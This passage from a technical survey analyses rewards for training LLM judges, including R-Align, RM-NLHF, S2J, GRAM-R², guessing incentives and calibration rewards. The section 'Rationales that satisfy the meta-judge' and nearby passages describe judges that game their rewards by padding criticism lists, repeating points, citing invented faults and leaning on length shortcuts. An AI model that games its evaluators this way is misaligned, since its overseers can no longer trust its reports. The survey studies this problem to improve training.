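| Right verdict, poor reason | 3 | +0.58 | −0.77 | −0.16 |
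| Wrong verdict | 2 | −1.73 | −0.77 | −1.44 |

R-Align discourages a right verdict with a poor reason exactly as much as a wrong verdict. RM-NLHF discourages it only slightly in this group, and would encourage it in a group with more wrong verdicts. (Lai and colleagues actually train with proximal policy optimization, but their reward makes the same distinctions.)

A reward for reasons also changes which pairs a judge can learn from. When all eight verdicts are right, the label reward provides no signal, but R-Align and RM-NLHF can still separate good reasons from poor ones. On hard pairs, however, R-Align's meta-judge may reject every rationale. All eight outputs then earn 0, and the judge learns nothing even if some of its verdicts were right.

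### Effects on reasons and verdicts

Lai and colleagues trained some judges with the label reward and others with R-Align, using the same pairs and otherwise identical settings. Each cell below lists the label-only judge's percentage first, then the R-Align judge's.

| Judge and benchmark | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 46.9 → 29.2 | 40.1 → 54.0 |
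| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 88.1 → 92.0 | 29.0 → 14.6 | 62.5 → 78.5 |
| 14B, PPE preferences | 65.7 → 65.7 | 45.7 → 26.9 | 35.6 → 48.1 |
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 73.1 | 44.6 → 34.6 | 40.4 → 47.8 |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 89.2 → 89.8 | 25.9 → 21.7 | 66.1 → 70.3 |
| 8B, PPE preferences | 63.7 → 63.6 | 47.4 → 34.9 | 33.5 → 41.4 |

Spurious correctness fell in all six cases, and fell below the level of the untrained models. The method therefore improves the reasons, as claimed, at least as this meta-judge measures them. Verdict accuracy hardly changed, except for a gain of 3.9 points on RewardBench 2 at 14B.

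The Qwen team's experiment is better evidence that rewarding reasons can improve verdicts. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3, once with the label reward and once with their combined reward, and tested them on benchmarks whose labels don't depend on any meta-judge:

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, label reward | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| 14B, combined reward | 86.7 | 79.1 |
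| 30B, label reward | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| 30B, combined reward | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Judges trained with the combined reward scored higher on JudgeBench, by 6.3 points at 30B (22 of the 350 pairs) and 9.1 points at 14B (32 pairs). Chance in the choice of pairs is unlikely to explain both gains. However, the comparison has only one judge of each kind, so variation between training runs could account for some of the difference.

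The gains vary by subject. Wang, Liu and colleagues stress the improvement on code, which HelpSteer3 includes, and argue that training on labels alone doesn't reliably teach a judge what correct code is. On JudgeBench, however, the 14B judge got only 2 more of the 42 coding pairs right, while the 30B judge got 8 more. Both gained the most pairs on knowledge questions, where the 14B judge got 17 more of the 154 right and the 30B judge got 12 more. In mathematics, the 14B judge got 7 more of the 56 pairs right and the 30B judge gained none.

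The combined reward also improved the judge's reasons, but mostly on the kind of data the judge had trained on. On HelpSteer3 pairs, where label-only training had lowered rationale consistency, the combined reward raised it from 0.251 to 0.372. On creative writing, which was unfamiliar to the judge, the combined reward prevented the decline but raised consistency only slightly, from the untrained model's 0.239 to 0.253.

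One-sided praise, which had become much more common under label-only training, fell to 0.05% of the listed reasons. This drop is less impressive than it looks, because a judge trained to match lists of faults gets little reward for praise of any kind.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, because the reward did not depend on whether the two agreed. They conclude that the reward needs to cover both the reasons and the verdict. A judge can therefore learn to list the annotators' reasons without learning to choose the answer that those reasons support.

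RM-NLHF shows a smaller gain in verdict accuracy. The researchers trained a 7B judge, starting from a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, on 164,000 pairs and compared it with a judge trained the same way but without the bonus. The judge trained with the bonus had higher label accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The published averages, 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without, exaggerate the difference because the 64.8% leaves out one benchmark on which the judge scored poorly. Over all seven, the average with the bonus is 63.4%, a gain of 1.9 points.

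The same correction affects the comparison with a version that also gave the bonus for wrong verdicts. That version averaged 62.8%, which is 0.6 points below the full method rather than 2.0, so the case for withholding the bonus is weaker than it appears. The training curves are better evidence for withholding it, since similarity to human critiques stopped rising and sometimes fell in the later stages when wrong verdicts also earned the bonus.

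### Rewarding the judge's own solution

For questions with a checkable answer, a judge's reasons can be bad because it never worked out the answer. Sun, Yu and colleagues found that models misjudged answers to 15% to 35% of the problems they had solved correctly on their own, depending on the model. They call this the solve-to-judge gap. When they put the correct answer in the prompt, every model judged about 95% of the pairs correctly, so most of the errors came from judging without the correct answer available.

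In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of $y = 3f(2x) + 1$, and the question asks for the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on the graph of $y = f(x)$. Substituting gives $7 = 3f(8) + 1$, so $f(8) = 2$, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. One of the two answers gets this right. The other divides the 4 by 2 instead of multiplying, gets the point (2, 2) and gives 4 as the sum. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem when asked to. As a judge, it praised the steps of the wrong answer, called the correct point an error and chose the wrong answer.

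S2J (short for solve-to-judge) has the judge write its own solution before it assesses the two answers. The judge earns 0.5 for a correct verdict and another 0.5 for a correct solution. Where the question has a known answer, a program checks the solution. For tasks such as creative writing, a scalar reward model scores the judge's own answer and both candidates. The judge earns the 0.5 for its solution if its answer scores closer to the better candidate than to the worse one. With candidates at 8 and 4, for example, its answer must score above 6. If the scalar model ranks the two candidates in the wrong order, the judge can earn only the 0.5 for its verdict.

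Sun, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs with each part of the reward separately and with both:

| Training | Wrong verdicts on problems the judge can solve | PPE Correctness | PPE preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 56.7 | 60.4 |
| Reward for the solution only | 44.5 | 53.4 | 52.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 30.4 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Both | 21.1 | 65.5 | 64.3 |

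Rewarding only the solution made the judge worse than it was before training. The Qwen team had a similar result when it rewarded only the reasons, because both times the judge learned to do the preparatory work without using it. With both rewards, the gap fell by more than twice as much as with the verdict reward alone. Label accuracy on PPE Correctness was 3 points higher, a modest gain given that the evaluation used at most 512 pairs per subset.

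Training with both rewards on mathematics pairs alone reduced the gap to 20.9%, and adding other subjects left it about the same. But the judge trained only on mathematics scored 54.7% on PPE preferences, below the untrained model. Adding knowledge questions raised the score to 59.8%, and then adding HelpSteer3 raised it to 64.3%.

S2J doesn't score the assessment, so it doesn't have to decide which reasons are good. A judge could solve the problem correctly, ignore its solution, write a poor comparison and still earn full reward if its verdict was right. The method works because using the solution is the easiest way to get the verdict right. This is true for mathematics but much less so for poems, because writing a good poem doesn't give the judge an answer to check the candidates against.

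### Training with few human reasons

Most preference datasets record only which answer won. Of the 164,000 training pairs in RM-NLHF, about 36,000 come with human critiques, all from HelpSteer3. A method that needs human reasons for every pair can't use the rest.

Wang, Liu and colleagues reply that collecting reasons adds little work. Annotators who have to explain their choices label more carefully, so projects that need high-quality labels often collect explanations already, and the only extra step is to write them as separate points. This helps only with future datasets, and they acknowledge that the need for good human annotation limits how far their method can scale.

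RM-NLHF uses a second model, MetaRM, to predict the critique reward on pairs that have no human critique. MetaRM has the same architecture as the judge, except that its last layer outputs a number. It takes the question, both answers and the judge's critique as input, and learns to predict the reward that comparing the judge's critique with a human one would give. On these pairs, a correct verdict earns 1 plus the predicted reward.

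The judge's critiques change during training, so a MetaRM that learned from early critiques gradually becomes less accurate. The researchers therefore update it at every step, first training it on the judge's latest critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs and then using it to score the critiques of the other pairs. In a smaller experiment, continual updating raised average label accuracy by only 0.6 points for a Qwen model and 0.8 for a Llama model, compared with a fixed MetaRM.

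The researchers also tried training without MetaRM, giving the bonus where human critiques existed and the plain label reward elsewhere. This did worse than using the label reward everywhere, which they attribute to a conflict between the two rewards. With MetaRM, human critiques for half of HelpSteer3 worked about as well as critiques for all of it. Both halves came from the same dataset, and they warn that the result may not hold for other kinds of data. They also note that HelpSteer3's critiques may transfer poorly to groups of people with different preferences. The full method lengthens a training step by 26% for the 7B judge and 17% for a 32B one.

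Lai and colleagues fill the gap with a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference rationale for every R-Align training pair outside HelpSteer3, given the label in its prompt. Wang, Liu and colleagues doubt that models can replace people in this role, but the R-Align results are some evidence that model-written references are useful. The 14B judge's label accuracy rose most on RewardBench 2, whose labels Gemini did not help produce.

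Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) rely even more on such justifications in *GRAM-R²*. They first train a preference-proving model on about 40,500 examples with rationales. The model receives the question, both answers and the label, and argues for the answer labelled as better. This is easier than judging because the model doesn't have to decide which answer is better, so it needs few training examples.

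The preference-proving model then writes several arguments for each of a million labelled pairs. To choose among them, Wang, Mu and colleagues score each argument $z$ by

$$\text{score}(z) = -\frac{\log p(z \mid \text{pair, label})}{\log p(z)}.$$

The score favours arguments that are probable given the pair but improbable without it. Suppose one argument has a log-probability of −40 given the pair and −100 without it, and another has −40 and −50. Their scores are −0.4 and −0.8, so the first ranks higher. The second is probably a stock phrase that would fit many pairs.

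The judge learns by imitating the chosen argument followed by the label, without reinforcement learning. Three rounds of self-training follow, each with half a million unlabelled pairs. In each round, the judge predicts which answer is better, and the preference-proving model writes an argument for that prediction. The judge then trains on the enlarged collection. To limit errors, Wang, Mu and colleagues take a majority vote over several predictions, discard those with low confidence, and remove examples whose arguments are malformed, too long or missing.

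None of these filters checks whether an argument is true. If the judge confidently picks the wrong answer, the preference-proving model writes a case for the wrong answer, and the judge learns from it. The selection score can't prevent this, because a false claim can be as specific to a pair of answers as a true one.

On RM-Bench, the version of GRAM-R² built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 10.1 points above an ordinary scalar reward model and 6.9 above an ordinary generative one. GRAM-R² also learned from 1.5 million unlabelled pairs, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the justifications.

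### The information in the rationales

A judge trained on reasons receives more information than one trained on labels, since each label is a single bit. A human critique may point out that an answer exceeds a length limit or invents a source, and a rationale from Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, contains some of that model's judgment. Perhaps any other method of giving the judge this information would help as much as the new rewards do.

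A supervised control would test whether the benefit comes from the reference rationales themselves or from the way the reward uses them. One judge would learn to imitate the rationales and then train with the label reward. Another would start from the same model and train with a reward for matching the rationales. If both ended up equally good, the benefit would come from the rationales themselves. The main comparisons in R-Align, the Qwen work and RM-NLHF can't separate the two explanations, because in each the baseline learned from labels alone.

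The R-Align results give some reason to take the objection seriously. GPT-OSS-120B, the meta-judge during training, has a spurious correctness of 37.9% on HelpSteer3 when it acts as a judge. The 14B judge it helped train has a lower rate, 29.2%. A meta-judge can train a judge to give better reasons than it would give alone because it can see the reference. This suggests that much of what the judge learned came from the references.

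GRAM-R², which was trained by imitation, supports the same conclusion. According to figures that Wang, Liu and colleagues collected, it scores 85.7% on RM-Bench and 81.0% on JudgeBench, close to the 87.1% and 82.0% of their own 30B judge. The comparison is loose because the two judges differ in their training data and starting models, but it shows that a judge can reach similar accuracy without a reinforcement learning reward for its reasons. However, GRAM-R² needed more than a million examples to reach these scores, while the Qwen judge trained only on HelpSteer3.

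Other results count against the objection. In RM-R1, imitating worked judgments before reinforcement learning barely raised accuracy. In RightDiff, the judge had first imitated a larger model, but its reasons still became less like the references once it trained on the label reward. A judge may therefore learn to give good reasons by imitation, then give worse ones after training on labels alone, unless its reasons are also rewarded. Neither experiment used the human reasons from HelpSteer3, so the objection could still hold for the Qwen method or RM-NLHF.

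S2J is the hardest case to reconcile with the objection. When a pair contains a correct and an incorrect answer to a maths problem, the better answer's result must be the correct one, so the label already reveals it. Checking the judge's own solution against that result uses no outside information. Yet training on such pairs alone reduced the gap from 37.3% to 20.9%, lower than the verdict reward achieved on the full mix of subjects. The objection still applies to creative tasks, because their reward comes from a separate scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2.

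### Rationales that satisfy the meta-judge

Rewarding reasons also gives the judge a new target to exploit. The meta-judge reads only text, so it can accept a rationale that sounds right but played no part in the verdict.

This happened repeatedly during the development of RM-NLHF. The researchers first measured similarity by recall, the share of the human's points that the judge mentions. The judge learned to write very many criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its accuracy on benchmarks. The researchers switched to the F1 score, which also penalizes criticisms that match none of the human's points. Late in training, the judge began repeating the same criticism. Its outputs became extremely long, and its reward for reasons rose while its reward for verdicts fell. The researchers then instructed the scoring model to check for repetition first. Each fix stops a known trick, but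 the judge may find others.

The Qwen team's one-to-one matching stops a judge from earning credit twice for the same reason, but the judge can still raise its average precision by padding its list. The formula divides by the number of human reasons, not the number the judge lists, so an unmatched reason at the end of the list doesn't lower the score. In the earlier example, the judge earned 0.42 with three reasons. If it adds seven more and the last one happens to match, it earns another (3/10)/4 = 0.075. Training doesn't limit the number of reasons, but the evaluation does, so longer lists can't explain the rise in rationale consistency.

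R-Align's all-or-nothing check is open to a different kind of padding. The meta-judge checks whether the rationale names the decisive factors, so a judge can improve its chances by mentioning every common fault that might apply. Under its instructions, the meta-judge must reject invented reasons, but it may miss them because its main task is to compare the rationale with the reference, not to verify each claim against the answers.

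One reply to this objection is that R-Align and the Qwen team both evaluated their judges' reasons with a different model from the one that supplied the training reward, so a trick that worked only on the training meta-judge wouldn't improve the published scores. This protects R-Align less than it might seem to, because Lai and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B as the training meta-judge for its agreement with the evaluator, and Gemini 3 Pro prepared the references for both training and testing. A better reply is that the Qwen judges also became more accurate on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where fooling a meta-judge can't raise the score.

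Mathematical proofs present a similar problem, since a proof often has no final number to check. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) as using a meta-verifier to penalize a checker for reporting defects that a proof doesn't contain. A meta-verifier can in principle determine whether a step is valid by examining the proof, because validity doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, whereas a meta-judge that compares a rationale with a reference can establish only whether the two agree.

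## How much each reward design pays for a guess

Most labelled pairs come without reference reasons, so training can usually check only the verdict. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that rewarding only correctness encourages overconfident guessing, even on open questions, where a blind guess is rarely right.

Consider again a judge that knows the better answer on some pairs and tosses a fair coin on the rest. Its wrong verdicts, a share $1-a$ of the pairs at label accuracy $a$, are all unlucky tosses, and it has as many lucky ones. The lucky share of its correct verdicts is therefore

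$$\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

If a judge knew the better answer in some pairs and guessed the rest at even odds, luck would account for a third of its correct verdicts at 75% accuracy, 54% at 65%, and 69% at 59.2%, which is J1 8B's accuracy on PPE Correctness. If a model instead knew the answers to 65% of a set of open questions and guessed the rest from a thousand equally likely options, luck would account for about one correct answer in 1,900.

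### The margin for checking

Under the label reward, a judge that guesses at random earns 0.5 on average, and a judge that uses a check that is right with probability $p$ earns $p$ on average. The judge therefore earns more by using any check that works better than chance than by guessing, but the gain is only $p - 0.5$, which is 0.1 for a check that is right 60% of the time.

A length penalty can make a guess score higher than a reasoned assessment. Suppose training subtracts 0.0003 for each token. A 500-token assessment that is right 60% of the time earns an average of 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45, while a 20-token guess earns 0.5 − 0.006 = 0.494. On an easier pair, where the same assessment is right 90% of the time, it earns 0.75, which is still more than the guess. The penalty therefore discourages assessment on hard pairs before easy ones, since assessment improves the judge's accuracy least on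 hard pairs.

Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) report in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* that rewarding the shortest reasoning drove its length to zero. They were training a general model with a judge's verdicts rather than training the judge itself, but the trade-off is the same.

Rewarding longer reasoning doesn't produce better checks either. In JudgeLRM, Chen and colleagues tried a bonus of 0.2 for reasoning longer than 120 tokens and a penalty of 1 for reaching the token limit. Agreement with human labels stayed at 78.3%, and the F1 score fell from 75.1 to 71.3.

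### The average update from coin tosses

If the judge guesses by fair coin toss, all eight guesses in a group are the same with probability $2 \times (1/2)^8 = 1/128$. In the other 99.2% of groups, GRPO computes non-zero advantages and changes the judge's weights.

For the rationales, these changes cancel on average. If the verdict is a coin toss, any rationale is as likely to precede a lucky verdict as an unlucky one. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so

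$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}_i \nabla \log \pi(c_i)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}_i\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(c_i)\big] = 0.$$

(This ignores clipping.) Individual updates still move the weights at random, so the tosses add noise to training.

The verdict itself is different, because on any single pair the update does favour the labelled letter. Suppose the label is A and a share $q$ of the eight tosses is correct. Raising the judge's log-odds of naming A by a small amount raises the log-probability of each A verdict by half that amount and lowers that of each B verdict by half. Weighting these effects by the advantages gives an average push towards A of

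$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q\sqrt{\tfrac{1-q}{q}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-q)\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}} = \sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

For a pair labelled A, the push towards A averages 0.46 over all outcomes of eight tosses. A pair labelled B gives an equal push towards B. If the labels are balanced and the judge cannot distinguish the two kinds of pair, the pushes cancel.

The pushes from random guesses don't cancel out if the judge can see a cue that predicts the label. Suppose the longer answer is labelled better on 60% of the pairs where the judge guesses at random, and the judge can tell which answer is longer. The average push towards the longer answer is then 0.46 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.09. A sound check that is right on 80% of the same pairs gets a push of 0.46 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.28. The label reward reinforces each in proportion to how far it beats chance. If the judge can't yet do the sound check, length is the only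 one of the two that training can reinforce.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 100 steps and gave each of its solutions a reward of 0 or 1 by coin toss. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by 0.65 points from 72.2%, which was not statistically significant. Training with the answer key raised it to 76.9%. They also cite earlier work in which Qwen models did improve under random rewards, so random rewards may not cancel out in every training recipe.

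### Which pairs supply the updates

A judge that is right with probability $p$ on a pair produces eight identical verdicts with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, and the label reward then provides no signal:

| Probability of a correct verdict | Groups of 8 with no signal |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% |
| 0.80 | 16.8% |
| 0.95 | 66.3% |
| 0.99 | 92.3% |

Suppose the judge guesses at random on half of its training pairs and is right 95% of the time on the other half. The guessed pairs then account for 75% of the groups that provide a training signal.

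Some developers discard uniform groups and draw new prompts until the batch is full. This doesn't change the 75%, because the discarded groups had no effect on the update, but the judge trains on more coin-toss pairs at each step. The practice is reasonable if the judge can learn to judge those pairs; otherwise, most of the extra computation trains it on noise and shortcuts.

Raj and colleagues measured how much such filtering can change a training mixture. They planned to score 70% of their prompts with a judge and 30% with exact checks, drawing a group of 16 outputs for each prompt. Filtering removed 35% to 49% of the groups scored by exact checks and none of those scored by the judge, so the actual mixture was about 80% judge-scored and 20% exactly checked.

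### Rewards for one order and for both

The usual label reward scores each order of a pair separately, while one version of J1 rewards the judge only if it is right in both orders. The table gives the average reward for several strategies, assuming A and B are correct equally often.

| Strategy | One order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin separately in each order | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always name the first answer | 0.50 | 0 |
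| Follow an arbitrary rule about the text, unrelated to quality | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prefer the longer answer, which is right on 60% of pairs | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Assess unsteadily, right 70% of the time in each order | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Assess steadily, right on the same 80% of pairs in both orders | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The both-order reward penalizes guessing, but it also increases the length shortcut's advantage over a coin toss from 0.10 to 0.35. Under this reward, the shortcut scores higher than the unsteady assessment, even though the assessment is right more often in any single order. If the assessment's errors in the two orders are independent, it needs an accuracy of $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 77%, in each order to match a shortcut that works on 60% of the pairs.

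Under the both-order reward, a judge that can't tell which answer is better doubles its reward by following an arbitrary rule instead of tossing a coin. For example, it could always prefer the answer whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet. This fits the results in J1, where the both-order reward made the judge more consistent but not more accurate.

### Penalties for wrong verdicts

If a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1, a coin toss earns nothing on average. This looks like a stronger deterrent than the label reward, but GRPO's normalization removes the difference. For any $\alpha > 0$ and any $\beta$,

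$$\frac{(\alpha R_i + \beta) - \operatorname{mean}(\alpha R + \beta)}{\operatorname{std}(\alpha R + \beta)} = \frac{\alpha\,(R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R))}{\alpha \operatorname{std}(R)} = \hat{A}_i.$$

Changing the rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 means setting $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$. A penalty of 10 corresponds to $\alpha = 11$ and $\beta = -10$, and the advantages are again the same. As long as an output can only be right or wrong, a penalty of any size gives the same training. (The small constant that some developers add to the denominator makes almost no difference.) In versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, the penalty enlarges all the advantages by the same factor, which still doesn't favour checking over guessing.

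Whitehouse and colleagues tested penalties on the 8B version of J1 and, separately, a reward for correct formatting. The figures for JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval measure consistent accuracy, and the others measure label accuracy.

| Reward | PPE Correctness | PPE preferences | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct verdict | 59.2 | 60.3 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 | 48.3 |
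| With a penalty for a wrong verdict | 59.1 | 60.0 | 85.4 | 70.8 | 44.9 | 42.0 |
| With a format reward | 58.3 | 60.2 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 40.3 | 49.3 |

They conclude that rewarding only correct verdicts works best and that the additions make the judge slightly worse. But the penalty may have had no effect. If every output contained a readable verdict, the algebra implies that the first two judges had the same advantages throughout training, so any difference between them comes from chance in training or testing.

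The drop on FollowBenchEval is 13 of 205 pairs, which could be due to chance in which pairs were chosen. Sampling chance is a less likely explanation for the 2.6-point drop on RM-Bench, because a score on 4,000 samples has a standard error of about 0.7 points. That drop probably reflects variation between training runs, unless unreadable outputs played a part. If two runs with nearly the same objective can differ this much, a gain of two or three points from a single run is weak evidence for any reward design.

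### Unreadable output as a third outcome

A judge can also run out of tokens or leave out its verdict. If such an output gets a third level of reward, the equivalence no longer holds. The table shows the advantages for a group with five correct verdicts, two wrong ones and one output with no readable verdict.

| Rewards for correct, wrong and unreadable | Correct | Wrong | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
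| 1, 0, 0 | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 1, −1, −1 | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 1, −1, 0 | +0.73 | −1.60 | −0.44 |
| 1, 0, −1 | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

In the third row, an unreadable output gets a smaller penalty than a wrong verdict, so the judge has an unintended way to abstain. If the reward for a wrong verdict were −2 instead of −1, a coin toss would average −0.5, and an unreadable output would score higher than a guess. In the last row, the judge learns mainly to keep its outputs readable, and the penalty for a wrong verdict shrinks by almost half.

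Raj and colleagues discourage unreadable outputs in a judge they built from Google's Gemma 4 by giving them a penalty of 8 points. The lowest possible reward for a readable output is about −6, so the judge always does better to name an answer. This keeps the outputs usable, but guessing is still the judge's best option when it can't assess a pair.

### JudgeLRM's margin and confidence rewards

The judge in JudgeLRM gets 2 points for ordering its scores correctly and loses 1.5 for getting the order wrong. It gets 1 more point if both scores equal the recorded ones, or 0.6 if the order is right and the two errors add up to at most 2. If the order is right and the scores are at least as far apart as the recorded ones, it gets another 0.2, which Chen and colleagues call the confidence reward. Formatting adds or subtracts up to 1 point.

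Suppose the recorded scores are 8 and 5, and the judge has no idea which answer is better. It can put the scores it chooses in a random order. Leaving out the format reward, it earns:

| Scores the judge assigns | If the order is right | If the order is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 6 | 2.6 | −1.5 | 0.55 |
| 9 and 4 | 2.8 | −1.5 | 0.65 |
| 10 and 1 | 2.2 | −1.5 | 0.35 |
| 7 and 7 | (tie) | −1.5 | −1.5 |

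A judge that cannot tell the two answers apart does worst if it gives them equal scores, because a tie counts as a wrong order unless the recorded scores are tied too. It does best by guessing an order with a wide but plausible margin. Chen and colleagues give the confidence reward only for correct orderings, to keep the judge from blindly widening its margins. But a wide margin brings no extra penalty when the order is wrong, so the confidence reward favours wide margins however unsure the judge is. The reward for matching the recorded scores limits the margin, because the judge loses that reward when it assigns scores of 10 and 1.

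When Chen and colleagues removed the confidence reward and the reward for matching scores together, JudgeLRM's agreement with human labels fell from 78.3% to 75.8% on a test set of about 1,000 examples. The result can't show which of the two rewards helped. The recorded scores, which GPT-4 assigned, hold more information than which answer scored higher, so I expect the reward for matching them to matter more than the confidence bonus of 0.2.

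### Common and rare labels

In pairwise training, swapping the two answers can balance the labels. When a judge marks single statements as correct or incorrect, the labels often stay unbalanced because most statements are correct. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained such a judge on answers from Tencent's search engine, in which 86.86% of the sentences are correct. A judge that always answers "correct" therefore earns an average reward of 0.87.

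They countered this with an extra reward for catching an incorrect sentence and an extra penalty for missing one. Call both $w$, and let $p$ be the probability that a sentence is incorrect. Flagging it earns $p(1+w)$ on average, and passing it earns $(1-p) - pw$, so flagging pays when

$$p > \frac{1}{2(1+w)}.$$

With no extra reward, the judge should flag a sentence only if it is more likely wrong than right. With $w = 1$, it should flag any sentence with more than a 25% chance of being wrong.

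GRPO's normalization could cancel this weighting as well. All outputs for one sentence are scored against the same label, so a group scored on that label alone has only two possible rewards. The weighting remains if the reward also depends on something else, and here it includes a term for judging whether the sentence agrees with its supporting documents.

Ma and colleagues compared three rewards, each time starting from a judge trained by imitation. Rewarding correctness alone made the judge worse than imitation on both of their measures. Adding the term for agreement with the documents helped on one measure. Only the version with the extra reward and penalty beat imitation on both, and it was the only one whose F1 score for incorrect sentences rose during training. The final gain in F1 was small, from 0.338 to 0.345. The judge also identified the worst answer for 36.9% of the 214 test queries,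 up from 36.4%, a difference of about one query.

### Letting the judge abstain

A penalty can discourage guessing if the judge has a legitimate alternative. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a model 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-c$ for a wrong answer. Answering with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - c(1-p)$, which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of $c = 1$ for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with $c = 3$ only if it is more than 75% sure. A penalty of 1 already rules out most guesses on open questions, but it rules out none for a pairwise judge, which can always reach 50% by choosing at random. Abstaining has a higher expected reward than a random choice only if the penalty exceeds 1.

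*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) fixes the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and varies the reward $r$ for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when $p > (1+r)/2$. Setting $r = 0.5$ gives the same 75% threshold as $c = 3$. The two sets of rewards differ only in shift and scale, so GRPO computes the same advantages for both.

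Allowing abstention can stop a judge from learning early in training. With $c = 3$, a judge that is right on 60% of the pairs averages 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 when it gives a verdict and 0 when it abstains. Unless it can already tell which pairs it is likely to get right, training pushes it to abstain everywhere. Once all eight outputs for a pair abstain, they all earn 0, so the reward gives no signal for learning to assess that pair.

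*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers a theory of this kind of collapse. It notes that several groups had already reported an "abstention trap" and vanishing gradients as engineering problems, although others had trained successfully with three-level rewards. It proposes that the model always answer and state its confidence.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Suppose the judge gives a verdict and a probability $s$ that the verdict is right. Let $y$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if not. The Brier reward is $1 - (s-y)^2$. If the judge is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is

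$$1 - p(1-s)^2 - (1-p)s^2.$$

The derivative with respect to $s$ is $2(p-s)$, so the judge's expected reward is highest when $s$ equals the true probability $p$. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. A judge that is right half the time averages a reward of 0.75 if it states 50% and 0.5 if it states 100%.

The Brier reward alone gives no reason to choose the better answer. A judge that is 80% sure of A can name A with 80% confidence or B with 20% confidence and expect the same reward. On an open question, a model can even give an answer that is certainly wrong, state a confidence of zero and earn the maximum. Damani and colleagues therefore add the label reward:

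$$R = y - (s-y)^2.$$

With honest confidence, the expected value is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. With a claim of certainty, it is $2p - 1$.

| Probability of a correct verdict | Label reward | Combined reward, honest | Combined reward, claiming certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The combined reward also gives a judge more incentive to check the answers instead of guessing. Replacing a coin toss with a check that is right 80% of the time adds 0.39 to the average reward, compared with 0.30 under the label reward. The difference is small on hard pairs, where a check that is right 60% of the time adds 0.11 instead of 0.10.

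Damani and colleagues prove that this works for the Brier score and other bounded scoring rules, but not for the logarithmic score. On an open question, an honest model that is 50% sure would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 with the logarithmic score, less than the 0 it would get for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. This failure can't affect a pairwise judge, because its two possible verdicts have probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the logarithmic score treats them symmetrically, and the label reward favours the likelier one. The remaining practical drawback is that the penalty for a single confident mistake has no limit.

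A judge can report its confidence accurately and still rely on a shortcut. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer, is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its average reward is 0.36, compared with 0.25 for a judge that guesses at random and states 50%.

### Confidence rewards under GRPO

If all eight outputs for a pair state 50% confidence, the Brier term is the same for each and cancels out of the advantages. The four correct guesses still get +1 and the four wrong ones −1, so the noise from guessing remains.

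The combined reward has an effect when stated confidence varies. Suppose four of eight coin tosses claim certainty and four state 50%, with two right and two wrong of each kind. The advantages are:

| Verdict | Claims certainty | States 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.09 | +0.78 |
| Wrong | −1.41 | −0.47 |

The outputs that express certainty average −0.16, and those that state 50% average +0.16. Training therefore favours expressing uncertainty, but a guess stated with certainty that happens to be right still gets the largest reward in the group.

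Confidence rewards also provide a signal when all the verdicts agree, which happened in 78% of the groups when Raj and colleagues trained their judge. Dividing by the standard deviation can then exaggerate small differences in confidence. Suppose eight verdicts are all correct, and four state 100% while four state 95%. Their rewards are 1 and 0.9975, but normalization turns these into advantages of +1 and −1. Raj and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so that small differences in calibration stay small.

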